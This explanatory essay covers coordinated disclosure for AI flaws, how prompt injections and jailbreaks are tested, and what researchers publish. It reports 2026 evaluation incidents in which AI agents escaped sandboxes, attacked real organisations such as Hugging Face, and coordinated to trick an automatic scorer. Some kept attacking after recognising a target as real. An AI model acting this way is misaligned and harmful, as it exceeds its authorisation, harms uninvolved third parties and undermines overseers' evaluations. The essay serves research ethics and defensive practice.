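# Responsible disclosure in AI vulnerability research: which systems may be tested, and how findings are published

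## What AI security researchers test, report and publish

Responsible disclosure means telling the people who can fix a security weakness about it before telling everyone else. Software security researchers developed its conventions over about thirty years, and researchers who study AI systems are now adapting them. It also covers which systems researchers may attack and how much of a successful attack they should publish. Norms for AI are less settled than those for ordinary software. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) drew on informal discussions among people who test AI models, whose expectations varied widely on whether to notify a company before publication and whether to release findings, methods or prompts at all.

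### One finding, three decisions

Suppose a researcher is studying an assistant that reads its users' email and can send messages for them. She finds that a few sentences hidden in an incoming message make the assistant forward a private document to a stranger in 40 of 100 trials. The same sentences also work on a different developer's open-weight model, which can't be recalled because anyone can download its parameters.

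She found a prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in material an AI system reads that make the system act against its user or operator. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its safeguards should refuse, and it is universal if it works across many harmful requests. The person who types a jailbreak usually wants the forbidden output, while a prompt injection may harm someone who only received an e-mail.

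Researchers can attack an open-weight model on their own computers as often as they like without touching anyone's data. A deployed assistant is in use by other people, and every test runs on the vendor's servers, so researchers can limit themselves to accounts they own or ask for permission. They can also test a deliberately vulnerable system, which is software or a test network built with known weaknesses so that people or AI agents can attack it harmlessly. Vendors who permit testing usually publish rules of engagement, the written limits on systems, accounts, data and actions, with instructions on when to stop. Some add a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban researchers who test in good faith within those rules. The safest target is often not the most informative. Longpre and colleagues observed that researchers prefer to test systems with millions of users, where the risk is immediate,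 but rigorous work needs deep access to the model, which proprietary systems rarely give.

The researcher also has to decide whom to tell. The assistant's vendor can change the assistant but not the open-weight model. That model's developer can release a better version, but the old copies stay on other people's machines, and companies she has never heard of may have built products on them. Each extra person she tells could protect more users, but could also leak the details during the embargo, the period when those who know of a flaw keep it private.

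Finally, she must decide what to publish. She could announce only that the flaw exists, add the success rates, or print the hidden sentences. Under tiered publication, she would divide her materials into sets with different audiences and release conditions. Under full disclosure, she would publish every technical detail, whether or not she notifies the vendor. Her choice depends on the earlier ones, because a publication date that suits the assistant's vendor, who may have a fix running by then, doesn't help people who still use the old open-weight model.

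### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Software security has a fairly narrow definition of what should be reported. MITRE, the non-profit that manages the public catalogue of Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), defines a vulnerability as a problem resulting from a weakness that someone can exploit, with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. Many problems with AI fall outside this definition. A model can give dangerous advice, or treat one group of people worse than another, without leaking data or crashing. The broader term "AI flaw" covers any behaviour of an AI system that breaks its security or safety requirements, even if it has not hurt anyone yet. When a flaw does cause harm, people who keep records of such events call the event an incident.

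The typical software vulnerability comes from an error in code, which engineers can find and correct. A machine-learning model's mistakes can't be traced to a line of code in this way, and its makers expect it to make some. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) illustrates the difference with a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one e-mail is nearly worthless, and even thousands of missed e-mails may require only routine retraining, but a report that describes an easy way round the filter is valuable. A finder therefore has to show a pattern. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel) recommends that reports about a model's outputs state how often the bad output appears for the relevant prompts (for example, 40 times in 100), which gives the vendor much more information than a screenshot does.

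A repair may make an attack less likely to succeed without stopping it. Suppose the vendor retrains the assistant and the success rate drops from 40 in 100 to 3 in 100. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 100 messages still has about a 95 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰). For the same reason, a vendor who tries the attack 100 times after the fix and sees no success cannot rule out a remaining rate of 3 per cent, since an attack with that rate would fail all 100 times in about one test in twenty. Cattell and colleagues point out that a later version of the model may also bring the problem back, and they propose that vendors keep the evidence from each accepted report and rerun it periodically. Users of hosted models often cannot see which version they are using, so an outsider may be unable to reproduce a flaw that the vendor has fixed without announcing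 it.

Whether a behaviour counts as a flaw can depend on the product around the model. Prompt injection may pose little risk to a basic chatbot with no access to anything, but it poses a serious risk to an assistant with access to e-mail. At the time of the 2024 paper, Microsoft's AI bounty programme, which pays for reports, excluded prompt injections unless they reached privileged information belonging to other users. A developer may also release a base model with no protections and tell customers to add their own. Following the hidden sentences in the invented case could therefore be a serious flaw in the assistant, while the developer of the open-weight model could consider it expected behaviour.

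A flaw in one model is often present in others too, and Longpre and Appel call such flaws "transferable". Some flaws are so widespread that there is nobody obvious to notify. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that has handled vulnerability reports for decades, once issued a note on a weakness shared by all classifiers trained with gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its errors. CERT/CC's *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017), in its later web edition, discusses the question of whom to contact about such a weakness. The algorithm's inventors did not put it in anyone's product, and there is no easy way to tell which products contain a model trained with it.

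### The parties and the path of a report

CERT/CC's *Understanding CVD* (coordinated vulnerability disclosure) distinguishes the finder, who discovers the flaw, from the reporter, who tells the vendor, though one person usually does both. The vendor makes or maintains the product, and deployers, who may be companies or ordinary users, install the fix. A coordinator helps when several vendors share a problem or when a vendor does not answer. Governments can also coordinate, as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does in the United States. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* gives the aim as simultaneous disclosure by the agency, the vendor and the reporter. Governments also advise vendors. In July, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) announced joint guidance with CISA and agencies in Japan and the Netherlands on running a disclosure programme.

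CERT/CC divides the process into six phases, adapted from an international standard. For the e-mail assistant they would run roughly as follows.

1. Discovery. The researcher finds the hidden sentences, repeats the attack enough times to estimate a rate, and records the model version and settings.
2. Reporting. She writes to the assistant's vendor and to the open-weight model's developer, or sends the report to a coordinator who can reach both.
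3. Validation and prioritisation. Each recipient tries to reproduce the behaviour, decides whether it is a flaw in that product, and ranks it against other work.
4. Remediation. The vendor might retrain the model, filter incoming text, or require the user's approval before the assistant sends a document. The researcher checks whether the change works.
5. Public awareness. The researcher, the vendor or the coordinator publishes an advisory, with as much detail as they have settled on.
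6. Deployment. Users install the fix, or the vendor applies it for them.

Deployment comes last because people who run their own software generally have to hear about a fix before they can install it. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming available and users having it installed. The vendor of a hosted assistant can avoid most of this gap because it also deploys the assistant, so it can update every user's copy before anyone publishes the finding. With an open-weight model, by contrast, some people will never replace the version they have.

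In practice, AI reports often stall at the second step. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, run by developers, security bodies and public databases. Only 3 accepted anonymous reports, and 8 coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 fields to 53. Longer forms help recipients reproduce a flaw but discourage people from reporting it, particularly when the same flaw requires several forms. *FLARE-AI* found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors whose models might have the same weakness, so a researcher who tells one company cannot assume that the others will learn of the flaw.

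Several groups have proposed to fix this by routing reports through a central service. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes coordination centres to which organisations would subscribe by tag, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report tagged with one of its Llama models. FLARE-AI is a working version of this idea. Its single form produces a machine-readable report, which the reporter can keep or send to selected developers, databases and agencies. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* explains that a report can now pass from FLARE-AI into CERT/CC's case system, where specialists review it and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. It is not yet known whether this leads to more reports or faster repairs. Longpre and colleagues tested the form with security researchers, who filed real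 flaws they had found earlier, but left measuring its wider effects to future work.

### From CERT to "coordinated" disclosure

CERT/CC has coordinated disclosure since it was founded in 1988. Carnegie Mellon University's *Vulnerability Coordination and Concurrency* (2015) reproduces an advisory from December 1988 about a file-transfer program. CERT/CC at first told vendors privately and the public later, in limited detail, which some researchers found slow and secretive. Bugtraq, a mailing list for publishing vulnerabilities openly, started in 1993. According to one recollection in flyingpenguin's *The Beginning Wasn’t Full-Disclosure*, its founders wanted to crowd-source a job that CERT was not doing very well. By the same account, people had traded vulnerabilities in secret for years, and Bugtraq ended much of that trade because posting there was so easy.

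CERT had defenders on the list itself. Vixie (1994), in *Pro Disclosure*, argued that CERT did a good service if it reached vendors before everybody knew of a bug. In his account, though, attackers usually found and used a hole first. A well-meaning person then noticed and told CERT, and some vendors prepared a patch while others ignored the warning. CERT then announced that the hole existed, without giving details, and the remaining attackers learned of it too.

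The two camps moved closer in October 2000, when CERT/CC (2000) announced on Bugtraq that it would publish reported vulnerabilities after a set period, even if the vendor had no patch, except in extenuating circumstances. Elias Levy, chief technology officer of the security site SecurityFocus, said in ZDNet's *CERT to disclose software flaws* that full disclosure had gone from an extreme view to the accepted one over ten years. He added that its most contentious part was still exploits, the working code that demonstrates an attack.

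Coordinated disclosure means telling the vendor about a flaw privately, then publishing on an agreed or announced date. This compromise was commonly called "responsible disclosure", but many in the field have dropped that name because vendors called it irresponsible to publish without a patch and finders called it irresponsible to leave a flaw unpatched. CERT/CC's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* prefers "coordinated" because "responsible" carries this value judgement. Caudill (2015), in *Responsible Disclosure Is Wrong*, notes that the person who coined the older term had himself switched. According to CERT/CC, people still disagree, mainly about when to disclose, how much detail to give and to whom.

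### Extending the practice beyond security

Early efforts to bring AI into this system focused mainly on security. The Stanford working paper *Vulnerability Disclosure and Management for AI/ML Systems* dealt with intentional attacks, such as corrupting a model's training data or copying the model. Carnegie Mellon University's *On Managing Vulnerabilities in AI/ML Systems* (2021) examined what would happen if machine-learning flaws received CVE numbers. In 2024, Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed coordinated flaw disclosure, a parallel process that would also cover bias and other harms.

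Their proposal replaces the universal definition of a vulnerability with a standard specific to each system. The vendor publishes an extended model card, a document that states the system's intent (what it is for, with measurable targets where possible) and its scope (what it does not cover, including known problems the vendor will not fix soon). A flaw is unexpected behaviour outside that stated intent and scope. The submitter sends sample inputs and the outputs the model should not have produced. The vendor checks whether the samples support the claim, and then whether the behaviour violates the card. It may reject the report as out of scope or statistically weak. The submitter can then appeal to an independent panel, which may look at confidential vendor data that the submitter cannot see.

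In the invented case, an assistant would plainly be in breach if its model card said it acts only for its user. The open-weight developer could reply that its card doesn't claim any protection against prompt injection. This is a weakness in the proposal, because a vendor can reduce its obligations by saying little in its card. Cattell and colleagues address part of the problem with a "common use" clause, which brings a task into scope once enough people use a general-purpose model for it, even if the vendor never planned for that use. However, they don't specify how many people are enough, and they concede that nobody has standardised model cards.

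A trial followed at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024. The organisers gave participants a model card for OLMo, an open language model, and asked for statistically valid reports, with a panel to settle disputes. *To Err is AI* (2024) recounts that the organisers opened by telling a packed room of hackers they would fail to find flaws, and that the event ran into technical, legal and ethical difficulties. FLARE-AI later adopted a looser test, which counts anything that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy as a flaw, so a report can now qualify even if the model card has little detail.

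### Flaws that AI systems find

Researchers also use AI systems to search for weaknesses in other software, such as browsers and operating systems. These are usually ordinary bugs that the vendor can patch. The existing rules on private notice, embargoes and publication apply whether a person or a model found the bug.

AI changes the volume and speed of vulnerability discovery. CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* discusses the July 2026 guidance in light of the prospect of attackers finding vulnerabilities at "machine speed". *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, reported in the same month that the volume of AI-driven disclosures was overwhelming software maintainers. Easier searching plausibly also makes rediscovery, in which a second party independently finds the same flaw, more common. This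 matters because an embargo protects users only while no attacker has found the flaw.

### The main positions

The positions below answer different parts of the problem, and a researcher can hold several of them at once.

- Researchers should attack only systems whose owners have authorised the test, or systems that someone built for the purpose.
- Researchers may test deployed products without prior permission, provided they act in good faith and avoid harming users.
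- The finder should report in confidence and let the vendor decide when, and whether, the details come out.
- The finder should report privately and publish on a fixed date, even if the vendor has no fix by then.
- The finder should publish in tiers, with general findings for everyone and the dangerous details for people who need them.
- The finder should publish the full method, so that anyone can check the result and build defences against it.

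## Testing only authorised or deliberately vulnerable systems

The most cautious position limits researchers to authorised systems and deliberately vulnerable ones, because testing other systems can put other people at risk. Suppose the researcher with the e-mail assistant tried her hidden sentences on strangers' mailboxes. She would gain a publishable result, but the strangers might lose private documents. Her good intentions wouldn't protect them, and the value of the result wouldn't be enough to justify the test, because they had no chance to refuse the risk.

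Even careful testers can do damage by accident. Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, note that testers commonly start by scanning a network to see which machines are on it, and that a large scan can degrade services people depend on. An owner who has agreed to a test can keep backups, watch the logs and phone the tester if something breaks. An owner who doesn't know about the test has to respond as if it were a real attack.

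### Four principles from research ethics

The *Belmont Report* (1979) set ethical standards for biomedical research in the United States, and *The Menlo Report* (2012) adapted them into four principles for research on computers and networks. David Dittrich and Erin Kenneally led the writing of the later report, with funding from the US Department of Homeland Security. They argued that researchers should ask whether a study could harm people, even if it formally has no human subjects. This matters for AI because a researcher may think she is testing only a model when her test also affects its users.

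Respect for persons requires that people take part voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. It also covers people the research affects but does not target. In a test of an email assistant, for example, someone could volunteer his own mailbox, but it would also contain emails from friends and colleagues who have not agreed to the test. The researcher can avoid this problem by filling a new mailbox with made-up emails.

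Beneficence requires researchers to minimise probable harm and maximise probable benefit. They weigh the risks to individuals against the benefits to society, without counting benefits to their own careers. A hundred trials with invented documents would measure an AI assistant's failure rate about as well as a hundred with real ones, so using real documents would add danger and teach the researcher almost nothing more. Dittrich and Kenneally also advise researchers to plan for accidents, for example by keeping a list of whom to notify.

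Justice concerns who carries the burden of the research. Researchers shouldn't choose a group because it is convenient. For example, it would be unfair to attack a small charity's chatbot merely because the charity has no security staff to object. Choosing participants because they are willing and understand the risks is acceptable.

Respect for law and public interest requires researchers to find out which laws and contracts apply, be open about their methods and take responsibility for what they do. An AI tester would read the vendor's terms before starting and record who gave permission and which model version she tested. If the law conflicts with the public interest, researchers need an ethically defensible reason for their choice and must accept the consequences.

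These principles don't demand consent in every case. Under the US rules that Dittrich and Kenneally describe, an ethics board can waive it if the risk is minimal, the waiver doesn't harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the study would be impracticable otherwise, and the researchers inform the subjects afterwards where appropriate. It would be impracticable, for instance, to get consent from the owners of hundreds of thousands of home computers that criminals have hijacked. A network's operator can also sometimes consent for its customers. Limiting researchers to authorised systems is therefore stricter than *The Menlo Report*. A supporter of the limit could reply that researchers are poor judges of whether their own study deserves an exception.

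When the Department of Homeland Security asked for comments on the principles, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2012) urged it to follow federal privacy laws instead, arguing that the principles were unenforceable and gave individuals few rights.

### The "hypocrite commits" study

A study of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, shows what can go wrong when researchers test people without asking them. In 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether the kernel's reviewers would notice a change that secretly added a vulnerability. Using false names, they e-mailed the reviewers a few "hypocrite commits", their term for changes that appeared to fix small problems but made more serious ones possible. By their account, they stepped in before anyone added the flawed changes to the kernel, and the university's ethics board had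 concluded that the work was not research on human subjects.

The kernel's developers disagreed. In April 2021, after more dubious changes arrived from the same university, the senior developer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned its contributions and began removing earlier ones so that others could check them again. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper, which a leading security conference had already accepted. The experiment damaged the developers' trust and took up their time, first in reviewing changes sent in bad faith and then in rechecking years of work by other people at the university.

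*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich and Kenneally, 2012) warned that ethics boards with little technical expertise would sometimes exempt risky computing studies from review, and the board's conclusion in this case resembles that mistake. The experiment measured whether people could spot a deception, although it looked like a test of software. The researchers could have asked the project's leaders for permission without telling individual reviewers. The leaders could then have blocked the flawed changes, and the reviewers would have behaved just as naturally. An AI researcher faces a similar choice when she considers planting hidden instructions on a public website to see whose assistants follow them.

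### Permitted targets, from least to most risky

Deliberately vulnerable applications and benchmark ranges carry the least risk. A range is a test network, and many ranges include capture-the-flag tasks, in which a person or an AI agent must break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Nothing in a properly isolated range belongs to an outsider, so after a mistake the testers only have to reset the machines. Other researchers can also repeat the test. However, results from a range don't show how common its weaknesses are in real products, because its builders put them there. Testers also know from the task that there is something to find.

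A researcher can test an open-weight model on her own machines without affecting the other people who use that model. This is one reason such models appeal to benchmark builders such as the industry group MLCommons, whose jailbreak benchmark tested only open-weight models. These tests show how a model behaves by itself, but not how a product behaves once its vendor has added filters, standing instructions and connections to other software. They also can't establish that an attack works on a closed model.

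A researcher can test a deployed product through her own accounts, but this counts as authorised only if the vendor's rules allow it. If she attacks only mailboxes she created, the assistant can't leak other users' documents as long as the product keeps accounts separate, which may be what she wants to check. She can't learn how the attack would work against people with years of saved messages and different settings, or see what the vendor changes during her study.

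Live systems with written authorisation carry the most risk, because real people depend on them. Authorisation lets the owner refuse a test or prepare for it, but doesn't automatically protect customers or suppliers, who may not know about the test. An authorised test also can't reveal anything about the parts of the system that the owner excludes. Some companies also use authorisation to limit where their AI models look for bugs in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source software, which anyone can copy and test privately, but covers closed-source software only where Anthropic is authorised to do the research.

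### The parts of a scope document

The system's owner and the tester set out the rules of engagement for an authorised test in a scope document. A vendor that invites reports from the public publishes one set of rules for everyone. OpenAI posts its rules on the bug-reporting platform Bugcrowd, and a 2023 version gave more detail on some points. Together, the two versions illustrate most of what a scope document needs.

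- Target list. OpenAI tells researchers to test only systems that are in scope. In the 2023 version, OpenAI listed its own internet-facing infrastructure and cloud resources, and ruled out attacks on anything else.
- Test accounts. Researchers may interact only with their own accounts unless OpenAI authorises more. For a product like the e-mail assistant, the researcher would need one account to send the hidden sentences and another to receive them.
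- Synthetic data. OpenAI doesn't require made-up data, but it forbids using data that belongs to others, and invented documents are the easiest way to comply. If the researcher puts a unique phrase in a fake document and the phrase turns up in the wrong account, she has proof of a leak without exposing anyone.
- Network limits. The 2023 version excluded attacks likely to overload services, guess passwords in bulk or send spam. OpenAI (2026) added a rule in its Safety Bug Bounty, a programme for AI-specific flaws, that tests involving the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools, must respect the terms of any third party.
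- Stop conditions. If a vulnerability exposes other people's data, the researcher must stop testing and report it immediately. The 2023 version also told researchers who were unsure whether a test was allowed to ask before going any further.
- Data found by accident. The researcher must delete all copies. The 2023 version was less clear about what she could look at first. One rule forbade viewing anyone else's data, while another tolerated the minimum access necessary to demonstrate the flaw. A tester often can't tell whose data she has found until she looks at it.

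A vendor may allow research that its bug bounty doesn't accept. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks from its security bounty, but its safe harbour covers model-behaviour research that follows its rules. Its Safety Bug Bounty accepts prompt injections that hijack another person's agent only if the behaviour is reproducible at least half the time. The invented attack, which works in 40 of 100 trials, would not qualify, even though an attacker could keep trying until it worked.

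These rules depend on a person reading them and noticing when a test exceeds its limits. When an AI agent carries out the attack, someone has to put those limits into its instructions and enforce them on the network.

### Tests that reached real systems in 2026

*The Menlo Report*, written long before AI agents could attack networks, described how a researcher who runs malicious software on a private platform to study it could accidentally infect outside computers, even with several layers of protection. Dittrich and Kenneally recommended weighing this risk against the risks users face every day. That comparison is harder to make for an AI agent, which can target a particular company and spend days trying to break in.

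In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could exploit software flaws. The models ran in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have had no internet access, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026), drew on six days of work at OpenAI's premises. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, gives the main figures in a summary with the same title. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used an unsanctioned message board to help each other cheat, and 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. In their written reasoning,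 the agents' most common aim was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the escape partly to a shared service for installing software. The sandboxes could reach this service, which had limited internet access, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in it. The tasks may also have encouraged persistence. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on a message board were among those 198. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure what the models could do. It also wasn't running its monitors of the models' reasoning on these tests. In late May, an internal team had seen agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related outage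 in early July didn't understand what this meant.

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs, as described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In six of them, its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, with the earliest incidents dating to April. The models could do this without breaking out of the test environment because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it, had left the machines with a working internet connection. Anthropic had told the models that there was no internet access and that everything was a simulation, but had set no limits on where to look for the flag.

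In four of the six runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's web address, and the model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It kept attacking even after acknowledging in its written reasoning that the system was real. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. In the remaining run, a newer model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after concluding that the company was real. Anthropic is cautious about reading a trend into three incidents. The two organisations it was able to contact had not noticed the intrusions, so a laboratory can't rely on victims to tell it that a test has affected real systems.

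The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical report, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and caused no known harm. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that a second independent tester disclosed incidents on the same day.

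AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that the conditions were deliberately permissive and that the most serious incident was an attempt to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. This closely resembles what the Minnesota researchers did to the Linux kernel, except that in AISI's case no person chose the target. AISI's far higher rate, 10 runs in 122 against Anthropic's 6 in 141,006, is not comparable with Anthropic's because Anthropic searched past tests, most of which it had meant to seal off, while AISI's agents could go online from the start.

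Both companies have since changed how they run tests. OpenAI is building more isolated sandboxes and adding network controls, so that an agent that takes over one service can't use it to reach the internet. It now requires monitoring of a model's written reasoning during any training or evaluation with tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI is also training its models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations on the day its review found the first signs of trouble. It plans to monitor test transcripts continuously and check its suppliers more rigorously. It thinks a clear statement of which systems were in scope would probably have kept its models off the internet.

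The evidence that these changes will work comes mostly from the companies. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from this incident, so the estimate is weaker evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar one. METR and Redwood's agreement with OpenAI left safeguards and planned repairs out of their investigation.

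For anyone who accepts the argument from consent, these incidents mean that choosing a permitted target is not enough. Hugging Face had not agreed to OpenAI's test, just as the strangers in the invented case had not agreed to lend their mailboxes. The danger applies mainly to agents that can run code or use a network. A researcher who types jailbreaks into a downloaded model with no tools doesn't face it.

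### Whether benchmark results hold for real products

The main objection to the cautious position is that tests on safe targets can produce misleading results. If benchmark results don't hold for the systems people use, researchers may spare outsiders the risk of a test but leave them exposed to undiscovered flaws.

Lin and colleagues compared ten cybersecurity professionals with six existing AI agents and a new one, ARTEMIS, on a large university's computer science networks. The networks had about 8,000 machines, and every tester got an account with student-level access. ARTEMIS runs existing language models as a team. A supervisor assigns tasks to other agents, and a separate component checks each finding before submission. The researchers paid each professional $2,000 and asked for at least ten hours of work. They counted the first ten hours of each ARTEMIS run.

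The study had several layers of consent. An ethics board approved it, and the professionals agreed to have their screens recorded. The university's disclosure policy gave the testers a safe harbour and prohibited destructive actions. Before publication, its IT staff helped to fix every flaw the testers found. The network's thousands of users didn't individually consent, so the university in effect agreed on their behalf.

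A member of the research team watched each agent throughout and could stop it by ending the program, shutting down its machine or cutting its network connection. A member of the IT department monitored the network at the same time. Lin and colleagues saw no agent or professional go out of scope. The study shows that a live test can be supervised more closely than some supposedly isolated ones. However, its agents were weaker than those in the 2026 incidents, so it doesn't prove that the same precautions would work today.

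Each finding's score combined its technical difficulty with its severity, which ranged from 1 point for an informational finding to 8 for a critical one. A version of ARTEMIS that mixed several companies' models came second overall with 95.2 points, behind one professional with 111.4. Nine of its 11 findings were valid. A cheaper version that used only OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $18 an hour to run. It scored 53.2 and beat half of the professionals, though only 6 of its 11 findings were valid.

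The same GPT-5 model also ran in an existing agent called CyAgent, which makes it possible to compare a benchmark with the live network.

| GPT-5 running in | Cybench tasks solved | Score on the live network | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | 48.6% | 53.2 | 6 of 11 |
| CyAgent | 45.9% | 19.4 | 4 of 5 |

On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges, ARTEMIS and CyAgent differed only slightly, and Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to chance. Those results alone would have suggested that the two agents were about equally capable, yet ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as much on the real network. The gap in score was larger than the gap in the number of valid findings because ARTEMIS found flaws that were more serious and harder to exploit. It also kept working for the whole period, while CyAgent stopped after less than two hours. A short challenge on one machine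 gives an agent little chance to show such persistence. The study had too few runs for statistical tests, so the exact size of the gap is unreliable.

A follow-up experiment suggests another reason why benchmarks mislead. Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about four flaws that the professionals had found and ARTEMIS had missed. It then found each flaw at least once. It mostly had trouble noticing where to look, and a capture-the-flag task largely removes that difficulty because participants already know that the machine has something worth finding. Real networks also have clutter that challenges leave out. 80 per cent of the professionals found a critical flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS struggled to operate, while ARTEMIS got into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

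Even this study left out active defenders. The IT team knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that it would normally have blocked. Both the professionals and the agents would probably have achieved less against staff who were trying to stop them. Their ranking might also have changed, because ARTEMIS sometimes ran eight agents at once, which could make it easier to detect. Most current ranges also lack active defenders, as well as employees to trick and stolen passwords to reuse. An owner could make the defence more realistic by agreeing to a test without telling the defenders, as the leaders of the Linux project could have done with their reviewers.

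Benchmarks can also make a product look more dangerous than it is. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the infrastructure around it during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT product. The software around a model can also weaken its safeguards. In the university study, the coding agent Claude Code refused to attack the network, but ARTEMIS, which used the same underlying model, never refused. A refusal rate measured in one product is therefore a poor guide to how often another product using the same model will refuse.

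This is a strong reason not to rely on benchmarks alone. It is a much weaker objection to requiring researchers to get permission, because the study that exposed the benchmark's weakness was itself an authorised test. The university had reason to agree to that test, since it received a list of flaws and help fixing them. A vendor that expects embarrassing results has less reason to agree, and it can refuse access or set a scope that excludes the parts that most need testing.

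## Testing deployed products without prior permission

Supporters of independent testing think a vendor shouldn't choose who may examine a product the public already uses. If a few hidden sentences can make an e-mail assistant leak documents, its users are at risk whether or not the vendor has invited anyone to look for the problem. A vendor that controls permission can also give it to friendly researchers and refuse critics. Criminals don't ask for permission, so Longpre and colleagues worry that strict rules mainly discourage well-meaning people from studying weaknesses that attackers already exploit.

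They see a precedent in social media. Platforms used their terms of service to limit what researchers and journalists could study, and some researchers lost their accounts or received cease-and-desist letters. AI companies have even more control. Search engines work without an account, and many social networks show posts to the public, but prominent AI models require an account and show their answers only to the person who asked, so a researcher who loses her account can observe little.

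Vendors invite some outsiders to test their products. OpenAI selects a network of external testers through an application process and commissions their work, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Longpre and Appel call contracted research "second-party" and reserve "third-party" for researchers who have no contract with the vendor. Second-party testers may get better access, but the vendor decides what they work on. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on the 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues, reports that other researchers had to wait for access programmes that did not respond or risk losing their accounts.

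### How the fear of a ban changes research

Longpre and colleagues compared seven AI companies in early 2024 and found that the terms of at least six prohibited jailbreaks or other common ways of testing safeguards. These terms are meant to deter misuse, but they also apply to researchers who intend to report their findings. Only three of the seven companies appeared to have an appeals process for users who had broken the rules. Some of these policies have since changed. For example, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to research on model vulnerabilities after reading a draft of the study.

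The researchers knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who had reported that its product had a "visual plagiarism problem". A suspended researcher can lose hundreds of dollars because Midjourney doesn't refund subscriptions, and opening a new account is difficult once it has blocked her credit card and e-mail address.

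A ban can also end a researcher's other projects that use the same model, so people change their plans to avoid one. Some wait for others to try a method first. Others choose milder attacks, such as testing text answers when images or connected tools would reveal more. The researcher with the e-mail assistant would risk less by testing whether it can be made to swear than whether it forwards private documents, although the leak matters far more to users. In a talk on the proposal *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, the speaker added that researchers may also fear losing the chance of a job at these companies.

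This evidence comes from informal conversations among the study's researchers and colleagues who already test AI models, so it can't show how many people the rules deter. It leaves out anyone who gave up before starting, which would understate the problem, but the researchers were arguing for new protections and had a reason to collect complaints. They also observed that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, so the main deterrent may be uncertainty about who will be banned rather than a high chance of a ban.

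The rules also seem to affect which models researchers study. Much of the research used Meta's downloadable Llama models, partly because testing them requires no account, even though such tests reveal little about finished products.

### What independent testers want from vendors

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two voluntary commitments. The first is a legal safe harbour. The company would treat good-faith research as authorised, waive any terms that forbid it, and promise not to sue. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

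The second is a technical safe harbour, which protects the researcher's account, because a promise not to sue is of little use if she can no longer log in. The company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for research, offer an appeal when it suspends one, and reinstate researchers it suspended by mistake. It would also agree not to restrict a study just because the results might harm its interests.

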